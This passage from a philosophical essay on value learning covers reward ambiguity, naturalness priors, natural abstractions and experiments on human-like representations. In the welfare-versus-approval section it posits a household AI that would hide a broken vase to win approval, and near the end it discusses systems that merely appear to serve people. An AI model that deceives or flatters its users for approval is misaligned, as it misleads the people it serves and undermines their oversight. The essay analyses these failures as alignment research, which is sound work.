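They present this conclusion as a conjecture, and the argument for it has a gap. The sensible pair is complicated, but Karl's policy is very complicated too, and the pair could still be the shortest way of producing it. Perhaps Karl's brain contains a set of wants and separate, faulty machinery for pursuing them. A description of those two parts might then be the shortest program for his behavior, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most compact description of a brain divided it exactly where we divide a person's aims from his mistakes.

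Even then, simplicity would not rule out the reversed pair, in which the person has the opposite reward function and picks the lowest score. "He picks the highest score, with points for staying dry" is about as long as "He picks the lowest score, with points for getting wet."

Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. We could penalize programs that take a long time to run, but the indifferent planner runs as fast as Karl's policy. We could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but we could meet that requirement by using one degenerate pair for half of the possible situations and another for the rest.

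In physics, we could similarly move all the information about the history of the universe from the initial conditions into the laws. This makes no difference if we only want to predict what happens, because we use the laws and the initial conditions together. But a machine that helps Karl has to keep the reward function and discard the planner, so it matters a great deal how the information is divided between them.

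### Comparison with Lewis's exchange of worlds

Lewis also showed that perverse interpretations can fit all of a person's behavior, but he varied different things:

| | Lewis | Armstrong and Mindermann |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What varies | The probabilities and values of worlds that match in Karl's evidence and behavior | The planner and the reward function |
| What stays fixed | What Karl would do after any evidence, and the rule that he updates on evidence and maximizes expected value | What Karl would do in any situation, and how his surroundings work |
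| What Karl might want | Hidden agony, as long as ordering soup is still worth 8 to him | Anything |

In both arguments, one wrong assignment compensates for another. But Lewis's Karl is perfectly rational, and his perverse desires concern only things he will never observe. Armstrong and Mindermann allow Karl any degree of irrationality, so he can want the opposite of everything he visibly pursues.

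Lewis's principles would exclude some of their pairs. A man who reliably picks whatever he thinks worst has no good reasons for what he does, so Rationalization rules out the anti-rational and reversed pairs. It also rules out the indifferent pair, which gives Karl no reason to do one thing rather than another. But it allows the perfectly rational pair, because a Karl who only wants to do whatever he would do anyway has a reason for everything he does. To exclude that pair, we need a view about what people are likely to want.

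Lewis could also use Karl's internal workings as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix, where Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has three kings and two tens, and can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and have inferred from his manner that he will. In this hand, the reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites. If we could read the program Alice is running, we might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. Chalmers notes that Lewis's version of radical interpretation allows internal mechanisms as evidence, whereas earlier behaviorist versions did not. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out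 that this works only if the part of the program labeled as an estimate of her chances really represents them. To establish that, we have to say what gives an internal state its content, which is the question Lewis was trying to answer.

### From eligibility to probability

We can turn Lewis's preference for natural contents into a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence. Let L(h) be the length in bits of the shortest definition of a hypothesis h in a privileged language whose basic words stand for natural properties. The naturalness prior makes the probability of h proportional to 2^(−L(h)), so each extra bit halves the probability.

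Lewis takes adding, rather than quadding, as the default interpretation of Karl unless Karl does "something positive" to favor quadding. If naturalness is treated as a prior, this default becomes a ratio of prior probabilities favoring adding, and the "something positive" is evidence strong enough to outweigh it.

An ordinary simplicity prior has the same formula but allows any general-purpose language. A well-known theorem shows that definition lengths in two such languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. Enough data will outweigh any fixed number, but only if the data favor one hypothesis over the other, so the theorem doesn't show that the choice of language hardly matters, as people often conclude. Suppose that "Emeralds are green" is 8 bits shorter than "Emeralds are grue" in one language and 8 bits longer in another. A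 learner with the first language favors green by 256 to 1, and a learner with the second favors grue by 256 to 1. No emerald observed before 2100 will bring them closer to agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the fixed number can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single digit 0.

For Lewis, naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation correct, whereas a learner with a naturalness prior is using it to guess which interpretation is correct. The guess will be wrong if the learner's language differs from the one that helps to fix what Karl wants, or if the learner gives length too much weight compared with evidence.

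Still, any method that settles on one reward function has to prefer it to the others that fit the observed behavior. One of the earliest methods looked for the reward function that made the observed behavior beat every alternative by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust describe a 2007 result showing that this method is equivalent to using a prior that favors reward functions that are zero nearly everywhere.

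Using a language of natural properties doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument works in any language that can briefly express "apply this planner" and "pick the highest score", and a language of natural properties with enough logic presumably can. If we measure only the simplicity of the reward function and ignore the planner, the indifferent pair comes out simplest, because it gives everything a score of zero. So we have to settle the planner in some other way before naturalness can help us choose a reward function.

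### Welfare and approval

Suppose we have done so, and that a household machine is comparing two hypotheses about what Karl wants from it. One is that he wants it to promote his welfare, which takes 40 bits to define. The other is that he wants it to do what earns his approval, which takes 25 bits. (The numbers are invented, and a real definition of welfare would surely be far longer.) So far, Karl has approved of everything that was good for him and nothing else, so both hypotheses fit the data equally well.

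The prior favors approval by 2^(40 − 25) = 2^15, or 32,768 to 1. So if the machine breaks a vase, it will expect to serve Karl best by hiding the pieces.

Some observations could count the other way. Karl might pay for a medical test that he expects to bring bad news, or get rid of an assistant that flatters him. Suppose that each observation of this kind is twice as likely if he wants welfare as it is if he wants approval, and that they are independent of one another:

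| Observations | Odds of approval to welfare | Probability of welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32,768 to 1 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 32 to 1 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 to 32 | 0.97 |

It takes 15 observations to make the two hypotheses equally likely, and 22 for the machine to assign 99 percent probability to Karl wanting welfare. If each observation favored welfare by only 1.1 to 1, it would take 110 to make the hypotheses equally likely.

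Ordinary ratings of the machine's work would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because Karl normally approves of what he thinks is good for him. If he approves of something that harms him, the approval hypothesis explains his rating directly, while the welfare hypothesis can explain it only as a mistake. Each such rating would therefore be evidence for the approval hypothesis if the planner never makes mistakes, but neutral if the planner allows for ignorance.

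### What the prior needs

For the naturalness prior to lead a learner to the values that people intend, three conditions must hold:

- The learner has a privileged language in which to measure definitions.
- In that language, the intended values have a shorter definition than every rival that the data leave open.
- There is a natural way to divide values from errors.

On Lewis's theory, a canonical language has to exist, but nobody has to use it. A learner does have to compute with its language, and no one can define even a shoe in terms of quarks, so in practice the language would have to start from something closer to human concepts. Williams's objections that English would be an arbitrary and circular choice matter less to an engineer, who isn't trying to explain what reference is. But the trouble with "vert" and "green" remains. A learner that got its basic concepts from its builders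 would tend to attribute their idea of a good life to Karl, even if his were slightly different.

A shorter definition than each rival's may not be enough either. Suppose the intended values take 40 bits to define and there are 64 rivals of 45 bits each. Every rival is 32 times less probable than the intended values, but together the rivals are twice as probable. This does no harm if the rivals would lead to nearly the same actions as the intended values, but it could be disastrous if they all share a mistake. Another danger is that the reward function from the perfectly rational pair may have a very short definition. If the language has some way to refer to Karl, the function can be defined as "whatever Karl would do", even though his actions have no obvious natural property in common and a list of them would be extremely long.

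Advertising shows why values and errors are hard to separate. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. We could say that the advertisements gave Karl new values, or that they interfered with his pursuit of his old ones, and his purchases fit both descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a learner can't choose between these descriptions from observation alone, and that it also needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Lewis's Charity and Rationalization are assumptions of this kind, and a naturalness prior would have to be combined with them.

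### Recent work on identifying rewards

Several papers since 2025 make it clearer how much behavior reveals under different assumptions. Suppose we tell the learner that Karl plans ahead sensibly, apart from some random variation in his choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that his behavior still doesn't determine his reward function. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in situation s, and let β be the factor by which Karl discounts the future. We can choose any number h(s) for each situation and replace r(s, a) with

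r(s, a) + β × (the expected value of h in the next situation) − h(s)

without changing anything he does. Imagine that Karl gets a bonus for any turn that leads to the market square and pays it back when he leaves. Apart from the adjustment for discounting, the bonus and the payment cancel out, so his best route stays the same. But the bonus belongs to the turn and not to the square. If roadworks divert that street somewhere else, he still gets the bonus for turning and never pays it back. The two reward functions then recommend different routes, as Rawat and Rust point out for changes of environment in general.

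They also show that one reward function always fits perfectly. It scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it, so it is similar to the reward function in the perfectly rational pair. Assuming that Karl is rational therefore doesn't exclude such rewards, but observing him in more than one environment can. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that if an agent's actions have sufficiently different consequences in two environments, its behavior in both determines its reward function up to a constant. The proof assumes that the agent has the same reward function in both environments and that the learner knows how the agent plans.

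The problem is even harder if the learner doesn't know what Karl believes. Rawat and Rust count 321 unknown numbers for preferences and beliefs together in a problem with 10 situations and 3 actions, while behavior supplies only 20 numbers. Researchers therefore have to assume part of the answer. One group inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that the players want to win the game. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers all the models of the world that fit an AI system's behavior, rather than choosing one, and analyzes what the system might do in new circumstances if any of them could be the right one.

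Imperfect rationality brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in a milder form. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) discusses three economic models of people who choose imperfectly from a menu. All three remain ambiguous even when we know what someone would choose from every possible menu. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task. The learner's reward function then contains an error that no number of demonstrations will remove. If the learner misjudges only how random the demonstrator's choices are, it learns the right reward function on the wrong scale.

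*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, someone sets an upper limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible behavior. The method keeps only the reward functions that respect all these limits, so adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. If the demonstrators vary enough, the set can shrink to reward functions that make the best behavior optimal, even if nobody came close to demonstrating it. But a reward function that scores everything equally always stays in the set, much like the zeros in the indifferent pair, and Kim and colleagues need extra rules to avoid it. The limits also have to come from someone who can already judge how badly each demonstrator is doing.

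A correct reward function might still leave out why a person values something. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. A single scale of value can show that she likes both, but not that she wants one for the sake of the other. If the vaccine stopped working, a machine with only the scores would have no reason to stop recommending it. Karl's case is similar if he cares about approving of the machine's work only because his approval is usually a sign that things are going well for him.

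*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a learner on tasks with known reward functions, so that it can then infer rewards directly from behavior without assuming a particular planner. This might work for Karl's umbrella. We could ask people to stay dry, record their mistakes about clouds, and expect Karl to make the same ones. But to train a machine on welfare this way, somebody would first have to label outcomes as good or bad for people, including the bad ones that people approve of.

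## Whether human values are natural enough to be picked out

A naturalness prior can lead a machine to people's intended values only if those values have a shorter definition than the rivals that fit the same data. Nobody can write out the definitions to compare their lengths, but two debates bear on the question. Philosophers disagree about whether moral properties are natural enough for "good" and "wrong" to refer to them even when people apply the words by very different standards. AI researchers disagree about whether a system that predicts people well would need a simple representation of what they value.

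### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use moral words much as we do but apply them by a different standard. Williams tells a version with two communities. In Utilitas, people blame anyone who produces less pleasure than they could have. In Kantopia, people blame anyone who acts in a way they couldn't will as a general law. If a Kantopian says it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save many lives, and a citizen of Utilitas says it isn't, they seem to disagree, but they really do only if "wrong" stands for the same property in both places.

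On some theories of reference, "wrong" refers to whatever regularly causes people to say it, so it refers to one property in Utilitas and another in Kantopia. Speakers from the two places who seem to disagree could then both be right, like an American and an Englishman arguing about whether a "football" is round. This is awkward for moral naturalists, who think moral properties are ordinary properties of the kind science studies, and who often rely on causal theories of reference. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that Richard Boyd's theory, the argument's original target, was never vulnerable to it, because the theory includes an epistemic constraint. According to Suikkanen (2017), in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, Boyd's idea is that "good" refers to the property that governs the core uses of the word in an epistemically beneficial way, so causing people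 to say "good" isn't enough.

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson gave a different answer in 2016, using Lewis's preference for natural properties. They argue that if the Kantopians have the right moral theory, wrongness is so natural that "wrong" refers to it even in Utilitas, where the property of producing too little pleasure would better fit what people say. They count the basic properties of any serious science as perfectly natural, and they think moral theory is such a science, so they don't try to define wrongness in terms of quarks.

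We can score the two interpretations with the penalty points we used for "grue", one for each connective and one for each false sentence. Suppose that wrongness can be defined without connectives, that producing too little pleasure takes 200 to define, and that 80 of the sentences people accept in Utilitas are false if "wrong" means wrong. The moral interpretation is then better, because its penalty is 80 points rather than 200.

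Williams objects that other sciences have basic properties too. Perhaps economics or psychology needs the property of failing to maximize one's self-interest, in which case expressing that property would take no connectives either. A community of egoists might think that an act is wrong if and only if it fails to maximize the agent's self-interest. If their word "wrong" stands for that property, the interpretation gets no penalty points, while an interpretation on which it stands for moral wrongness still gets points for all the sentences it makes false. So the egoists would be right about what they call "wrong", and we couldn't disagree with them about it. Williams thinks that no account of naturalness will avoid this problem, because some community could always mistake another highly natural property for wrongness.

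Dunaway and McPherson's answer also needs naturalness to overrule what people say, and the example of Europe's ragged outline suggested that it never does.

It is also unclear how natural moral properties are. Suikkanen points out that we could take every possible good thing and list all its ordinary properties. Exactly the good things would then match one of the lists. For Lewis, a property is just a class of possible things, so matching one of the lists and being good would be the same property. But the lists might go on forever, and if goodness has no shorter definition, it is very unnatural. Non-naturalists, who think goodness is a basic feature of the universe that science doesn't study, could give it a predicate of its own in the canonical language, which would make it natural. A property can lie outside science and still be natural in Lewis's sense if the things that have it are objectively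 alike. Suikkanen argues that non-naturalists can use reference magnetism to explain what "good" refers to just as well as naturalists can. So we can't say how natural goodness is without first deciding what it is.

### One principle or many

If naturalness helps determine what "right" refers to, a simple moral theory is more likely to be true than a complicated one. Mokriski (2020), in *The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth*, argues that this favors monist theories, such as utilitarianism and contractualism, which derive all of morality from one principle. This preference for simplicity counts against pluralists, who think there are several basic principles, and against particularists, who doubt that morality consists of principles at all.

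Suppose a pluralist says that kindness, honesty and fairness all matter in themselves, and that we have to weigh them against one another. The pluralist's definition of rightness has to include all three and the rules for weighing them. A utilitarian's definition is shorter because it needs to mention only pleasure and pain, but that seems a poor reason to think that honesty matters only when it makes people happier.

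A machine with a naturalness prior would have the same bias. Even if Karl cares about honesty for its own sake, the machine might conclude that he cares only about pleasure and treat his objections to comforting lies as mistakes. As with welfare and approval, the evidence needed to correct this error may be hard to get.

### Wrongness and blame

Williams explains the agreement between Utilitas and Kantopia without assuming that wrongness has a short definition. On his theory, the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which she responds best to the reasons she has. Suppose Sally learns that Harry cheated in an exam, judges that this was wrong, and blames him. She also learns that he voted tactically, judges that this wasn't wrong, and doesn't blame him. We need to find a property that makes sense of both reactions.

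Assume again that the Kantopians are right about morality. If Sally's concept stood for producing too little pleasure, she would be blaming Harry for something that isn't in itself a good reason for blame. If it stood for something narrower than wrongness, such as deceiving people out of self-interest, her blame would make sense, but she would have no good reason to let Harry off for the vote, which might be wrong in some other way. Only wrongness makes sense of both reactions. This is true even if Sally is a utilitarian. She would then have a mistaken theory of what makes acts wrong, but she would still blame people because she thinks they acted wrongly.

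On this account, the connection between Sally's concept and blame favors interpreting the concept as wrongness. Green is favored as an interpretation only for concepts that people use to generalize from what they have seen. If Karl understands "grue" but never expects unobserved emeralds to be grue, interpreting his concept as green would make him out to be less reasonable, since he would be ignoring good evidence that unobserved emeralds are green.

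Williams accepts that the account has limits. Like Sally, Suzy blames people for what she judges wrong, but she also has a basic habit of inferring that an act is wrong whenever it produces too little pleasure. No property makes both the inference and the blame reasonable, so her concept doesn't definitely stand for wrongness. Williams also assumes that moral reasons apply to everyone, whatever their aims. If they apply only to people with certain aims, only those people's concepts are sure to stand for wrongness.

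Both limits matter for machines. A system that learns to predict which acts people call "wrong" may have nothing like blame, and it may not share the human aims that moral reasons might depend on. If so, Williams's argument gives us no reason to think that the system's concept stands for wrongness rather than for what people call wrong.

### Information that matters far away

The AI researcher John Wentworth has a different conception of naturalness. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about something that is relevant far away. If Karl looks at a tree from across a park, he can detect its height and species but not the exact positions of its molecules, because the air between him and the tree obscures their effects. An abstraction is natural if it summarizes everything about a thing that is relevant far away and doesn't depend much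 on what distance counts as far. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different kinds of learner will come to use the same natural abstractions.

Wentworth applies this to human values in several steps:

1. A system that predicts the world well has to predict people, so it must contain information about what they value.
2. This alone doesn't help us much. A simulation of every molecule in Karl's body would contain his values, but we wouldn't know where to look for them.
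3. Real systems can't track every molecule, so they need summaries. Neural networks that learn to predict images often represent trees very simply, for example by the activity of a single neuron.
4. Trees are messy products of evolution, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. So the messy origins of human beings don't prevent "human" from being one.
5. People have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of people should include their values as a distinct part.

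The last step is the weakest. We can see a branching pattern, but to infer Karl's values from his behavior we have to separate them from his mistakes.

In 2020 Wentworth gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. Around the end of 2021, he said he had meant this figure to cover both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85 percent. He was less certain that "human values" as a whole are a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures.

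The distinction matters in Karl's café, where interpretations that used the same concepts differed on how much he minded hidden agony. A machine could have all the concepts Karl uses to think about what he wants and still misjudge how much he cares about each thing.

### Two senses of "natural"

Lewis calls a property natural if the things that have it are objectively alike, while Wentworth calls an abstraction natural if it is useful to a wide range of predictors. The two often go together, since things that are alike tend to behave alike, but something can be natural in one sense and not the other. The flavor of a quark is perfectly natural in Lewis's sense, but it doesn't help predict when Karl will have lunch. Cars have a very long definition in terms of fundamental physics, but anyone who wants to cross a road needs the concept. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*,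 note that philosophers disagree about whether artifacts such as cars form natural kinds, but that cars are probably natural abstractions.

How useful a concept is for prediction also depends on what else the world contains. While there are many oaks, facts about the DNA they share help predict what distant oaks are like. If only one oak were left, most of those facts would not help predict anything far away. People can make a concept useful by acting on it. If investors began to pay more for grue emeralds than for others, everyone in the gem trade would need the concept of grue. But grue emeralds would be no more alike than before, so grue would be no more natural in Lewis's sense.

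Lewis couldn't replace his notion with Wentworth's without some further explanation of prediction, because a predictor represents the world, and Lewis is trying to explain what it takes for anything to do that. Engineers don't have this problem. They only want to know which concepts a system will learn, so usefulness to predictors is the more relevant notion for them. It also makes the prospects for human values look better, because values may be indispensable for predicting people even if their definition in physics is endless.

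### What the theorems prove

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, begin with Quine's problem that two models can make the same predictions but have quite different internal structures. They ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that her concepts will translate into those of another agent, Bob. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

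- **Mediation:** given the latent, the different parts of what she observes tell her nothing more about one another.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two distant regions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can work it out from either. Once we know it, we learn nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

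Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about what they observe, divide it into the same parts, and both have latents that satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out the value of hers. Bob's latent must contain all the information the parts share, since otherwise he could know its value and still use one part to help predict another. By redundancy, Alice's latent contains only information the parts share.

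They also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use the whole first part of the observations as his latent, because once he knows it, the first part gives him no further information about the second. He could equally use the second part. If Alice's latent must translate in both cases, each part alone has to determine it, which is the redundancy condition. Both results hold approximately when the conditions do.

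Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two friends each judge whether Karl is having a good week. Each says yes half the time, and they agree in 80 percent of weeks. Neither friend's answer determines the other's, so anything we could work out with certainty from each answer on its own would have to be the same every week. But something that never varies can't explain why the friends usually agree. So there is no exact natural latent here, even if there is a fact about how Karl's week is going.

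Even where natural latents exist, the theorems leave most of Lewis's problem unsolved. They assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Someone who expects emeralds to be grue makes different predictions about emeralds first seen after 2100, so the theorems don't explain why a learner should expect green ones. The theorems also show only that natural latents carry the same information. A latent that is 1 when Karl wants to stay dry and 0 when he wants to get wet carries the same information as one with the numbers swapped. Translating between them doesn't reveal which number stands for which desire.

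Karl's mistakes cause a further difficulty. Suppose the two parts are his behavior in two different years, and in both years he leaves his umbrella at home on cloudy days. A latent that satisfies mediation has to include everything that makes his behavior in one year informative about his behavior in the other, including his mistake about clouds as well as his wish to stay dry. Alice and Bob can both learn this latent and still disagree about which part of it is the mistake.

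Chan, Lang and Jenner examined Wentworth's work from before the 2025 theorems. They separate the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that we can describe those abstractions mathematically as redundant information. The mathematics could be right about redundant information even if most learners used something else. They also point out that the hypothesis needs the possible abstractions to be fairly distinct. One system might track how fast a gear turns and another its temperature, but a third could track any of endlessly many mixtures of the two. If learners could use any of these, they would have no particular set of concepts to converge on.

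They formally proved some of Wentworth's informal results but found that several of his key claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth largely agreed. For example, he had assumed that the information that survives over long distances would usually fit into a short summary, but he conceded that this may not be true in general. Few people work on such gaps. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

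### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

*Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* argues that betrayal, autonomy and fairness are natural concepts, as "tree" is, for a system that has to predict the whole internet. People constantly talk about them and act on them, and it is hard to think of a simpler set of concepts that would predict so much of what people do. One objection to the hypothesis is that human values are too varied and accidental to be natural. A learner that studied only rocks and stars would never arrive at the concept of fairness, and one that studied only medieval villages might not arrive at ours, but most current AI systems learn from what modern people write.

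This is a good reason to expect AI systems to have concepts close to ours, though it doesn't follow that they will act on them. A con artist may understand very well what his victim values. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a similar problem about Moral Twin Earth. A visitor there could know what is wrong both in our sense and in the twins' sense. She would still have to decide which sense to consult before acting, and no theory of what the words refer to would settle that.

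Wentworth proposes training a system to act on human values in two stages. First, one learner is trained to predict the world, and so acquires a simple representation of human values. We then train a second learner, which has access to the first, on feedback about what people want. Feedback is always an imperfect guide to people's values, so the second learner would do best in training if it modeled the process that produces the feedback, including its errors. But if the feedback is noisy enough, the second learner may never learn to model that process, and may use the first learner's representation of human values instead.

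Suppose the learner can refer to Karl's welfare in 5 bits because the first system already represents it, but needs 30 bits to describe exactly how he rates things. The learner then starts out favoring welfare by 2^25, or about 34 million to 1. If each rating favors the exact description by 2 to 1, that lead disappears after 25 ratings. If the ratings are so noisy that each favors it by only 1.1 to 1, the lead lasts for about 182. The ratings must be noisy enough to preserve the lead but accurate enough to rule out hypotheses that have nothing to do with Karl's welfare. Wentworth says there may be no amount of noise that meets both requirements.

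The example also assumes that the learner has no short way to refer to Karl's approval. But approval, like welfare, helps predict what people do. It shows in what they say, whom they thank and what they buy again, often more plainly than their welfare does. If the first system represents approval as simply as welfare, the learner starts with no bias toward welfare, and even a few ratings that reward flattery could make it favor approval.

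In 2020 Wentworth gave this second stage a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, assuming the first had produced a simple representation of human values. He gave the whole path about a 10 percent chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was a system that had only learned to appear to do what people wanted, and that people kept because of that appearance.

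Training might also give a system aims that don't match any single natural concept. Some critics of the hypothesis compare this with human evolution. Our ancestors lived among stars, rivers and predators, and they depended on having children, but people want a complicated mixture of things that reflects the conditions in which they evolved, rather than as many stars or children as possible. A system trained on ratings might similarly end up aiming at a mixture of Karl's welfare, his approval and quirks of the rating process.

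Others reply that developers control an AI system's training far more closely than anything controlled human evolution. They add that most people take their values from a culture that already has the concepts, rather than inventing them. That is true, but people also learn many concepts from their culture without coming to value what they stand for. For example, most people learn what a nation-state is, but hardly anyone wants there to be as many nation-states as possible.

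## What experiments with learning systems show

Experimenters can measure how closely a learner's concepts match people's, and they can see which concept a learner picks up when its training data fit several. They can't measure how natural a concept is in Lewis's sense, and success on either measure might have nothing to do with naturalness, so we need to ask what each experiment tests.

### Learning from human similarity judgments

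In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a learner picks up human values faster and more safely if it groups actions the way people do. They used 50 descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe." Some people rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and others rated how similar pairs of actions were.

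An artificial agent then had to find the highly rated actions by trial and error. In each of 1,000 rounds it saw ten actions, chose one and received that action's rating with a little noise added. It guessed the ratings of other actions from a fixed table of similarities. Suppose the agent steals a quarter and gets a low rating. If its table lists stealing a quarter as similar to refusing to pay a taxi driver, it will expect a low rating for that too. But if the table lists the theft as similar to buying coffee instead, because both involve small change, the agent will avoid buying coffee and learn nothing about refusing to pay the driver.

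The agent learned from only 25 of the actions. It then had to choose among the other 25 without learning anything further. Wynn and colleagues ran the experiment with similarity tables from 20 language models, whose correlations with the human table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. They also repeated it with nine other kinds of rating. The numbers below are correlations between how human-like a table was and how the agent did, where a bad action is one that people rated below 50:

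| Rating | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
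| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

On new actions, agents with more human-like tables did better for every rating except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that people don't share a view of difficulty because it depends too much on each person's abilities. For four of the ratings, including morality, agents with more human-like tables chose more bad actions during learning. These agents chose more actions just below the cutoff of 50 but far fewer terrible ones. When the researchers gradually moved the models' tables toward the human table, the agents' results improved, which makes it more likely that human-likeness itself helped.

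The experiment tests similarity to humans, and similarity helps with more than the values we would want a machine to have. Human-like tables helped with popularity and social status at least as much as with honesty and fairness. If Karl's feedback left open whether he wanted an honest assistant or a popular one, human-like concepts wouldn't obviously favor honesty.

A learner that starts with human similarities can find morality fairly easy to learn, however long its definition is, so the results don't show that agents learn whatever has a short definition. In a control experiment, the reward was the number of characters in the description, which is much easier to define than morality. The human table led to 72 bad choices in 1,000 rounds, and a table based on length led to 31. When the reward was morality, the human table led to 38 bad choices and the length table to 594.

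Tables of human similarity judgments may help because they already contain part of the answer, since people probably consider whether two actions are both wrong when judging how similar they are. The reward also consists of people's ratings, so an agent that learned what is moral would score no better than one that learned what people call moral.

Wynn and colleagues also gave the task directly to nine chat models. Most averaged less than one immoral choice while learning, and the correlation between human-likeness and reward shrank to 0.1. The task was too easy for them, presumably because of their earlier training on human preferences. The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, so a model could match them closely and still differ greatly from what people elsewhere value.

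### Matching people's ratings but not their distinctions

A model can match people's judgments about which actions are good and still fail to separate moral goodness from other kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya 2026) described 17 actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, in four versions each, with more and more grammatical errors. The correlation between morality and grammar ratings was only 0.05 for people but 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages.

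Cho and colleagues found the same confusion with prices. They mentioned a watch or clock in the background of each action and asked what the watch or clock was worth. Qwen2.5 7B's answers correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action and only 0.24 with the actual price. Confusion about grammar appeared mostly in open models, but morality also affected the prices given by some closed models, such as GPT-5.4 nano. The confusion went away when the experimenters interfered with the internal activity that carried moral value.

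The moral ratings themselves were excellent. Qwen2.5 7B's had a 0.97 correlation with people's, and bad grammar didn't affect them, so testing only moral ratings would have missed the problem. This is again a test of similarity to humans, and it shows that a learner can match us almost perfectly on one question while its concept of good applies where ours doesn't.

Models may also group moral concepts differently from people, or at least from psychologists' theories of people. One such theory separates concerns that protect individuals, such as care and fairness, from concerns that bind groups together, such as loyalty and sanctity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked for this division in the OLMo family of models and didn't detect it. Care and sanctity, which the theory puts on opposite sides, were close to each other. The models seem to have learned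 which moral concepts go together in text. If the psychologists are right, that may be a better guide to how people talk about morality than to how they think about it.

### Whether separately trained models share concepts

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they learn from different data for different purposes. This proposal resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks organized images in similar ways, while the weak ones differed from each other.

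Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented as most similar. They did the same for its caption with the language model. The score was the average fraction of items that appeared on both lists, so a score of 1 would mean that the lists were always identical. More capable language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a great deal left to explain.

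"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers three explanations for why different neural networks develop similar representations. One resembles a naturalness prior. Many representations fit the same data, but networks tend to find simple ones, and larger networks may do so more strongly. The other two are that a network with many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, and that a larger network is more likely to find the best one. All three would produce the same agreement, so the agreement isn't evidence that simplicity is responsible.

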